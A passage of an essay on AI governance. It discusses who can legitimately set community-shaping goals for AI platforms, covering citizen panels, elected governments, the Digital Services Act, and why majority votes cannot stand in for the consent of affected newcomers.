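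This works well when an organisation can list the groups its decisions affect. *A framework for designing AI systems that support community wellbeing* describes another such case, a university that used community-led methods during the COVID-19 pandemic. A platform can't make such a list for a feed that people read in a hundred countries. It could instead draw a random panel from the general population, including non-users, and give its members time to hear evidence and debate. But the panel would only be advisory unless the company committed in advance to following its decision.

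Elected governments have a better claim to speak for non-users, though they might prefer a kind of cohesion that keeps their critics quiet. They can set limits without choosing the goal. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks and to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling.

None of these procedures produces the kind of consent that an individual gives. In the valley town, a majority might vote for an app that warns residents about newcomers. The vote would show what most residents want, but the majority can't consent on the newcomers' behalf. A company that sets a guardrail for acceptance should therefore ask the newcomers as well as the majority where to set it.

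How much authority a company needs also depends on what it wants to do. If a trial shows that its assistant has reduced contact between colleagues, it can fix the assistant without first asking all of a town's residents. If it wants to make those residents trust one another more, it should first get their agreement on that aim, because the relationships it is trying to change are theirs.
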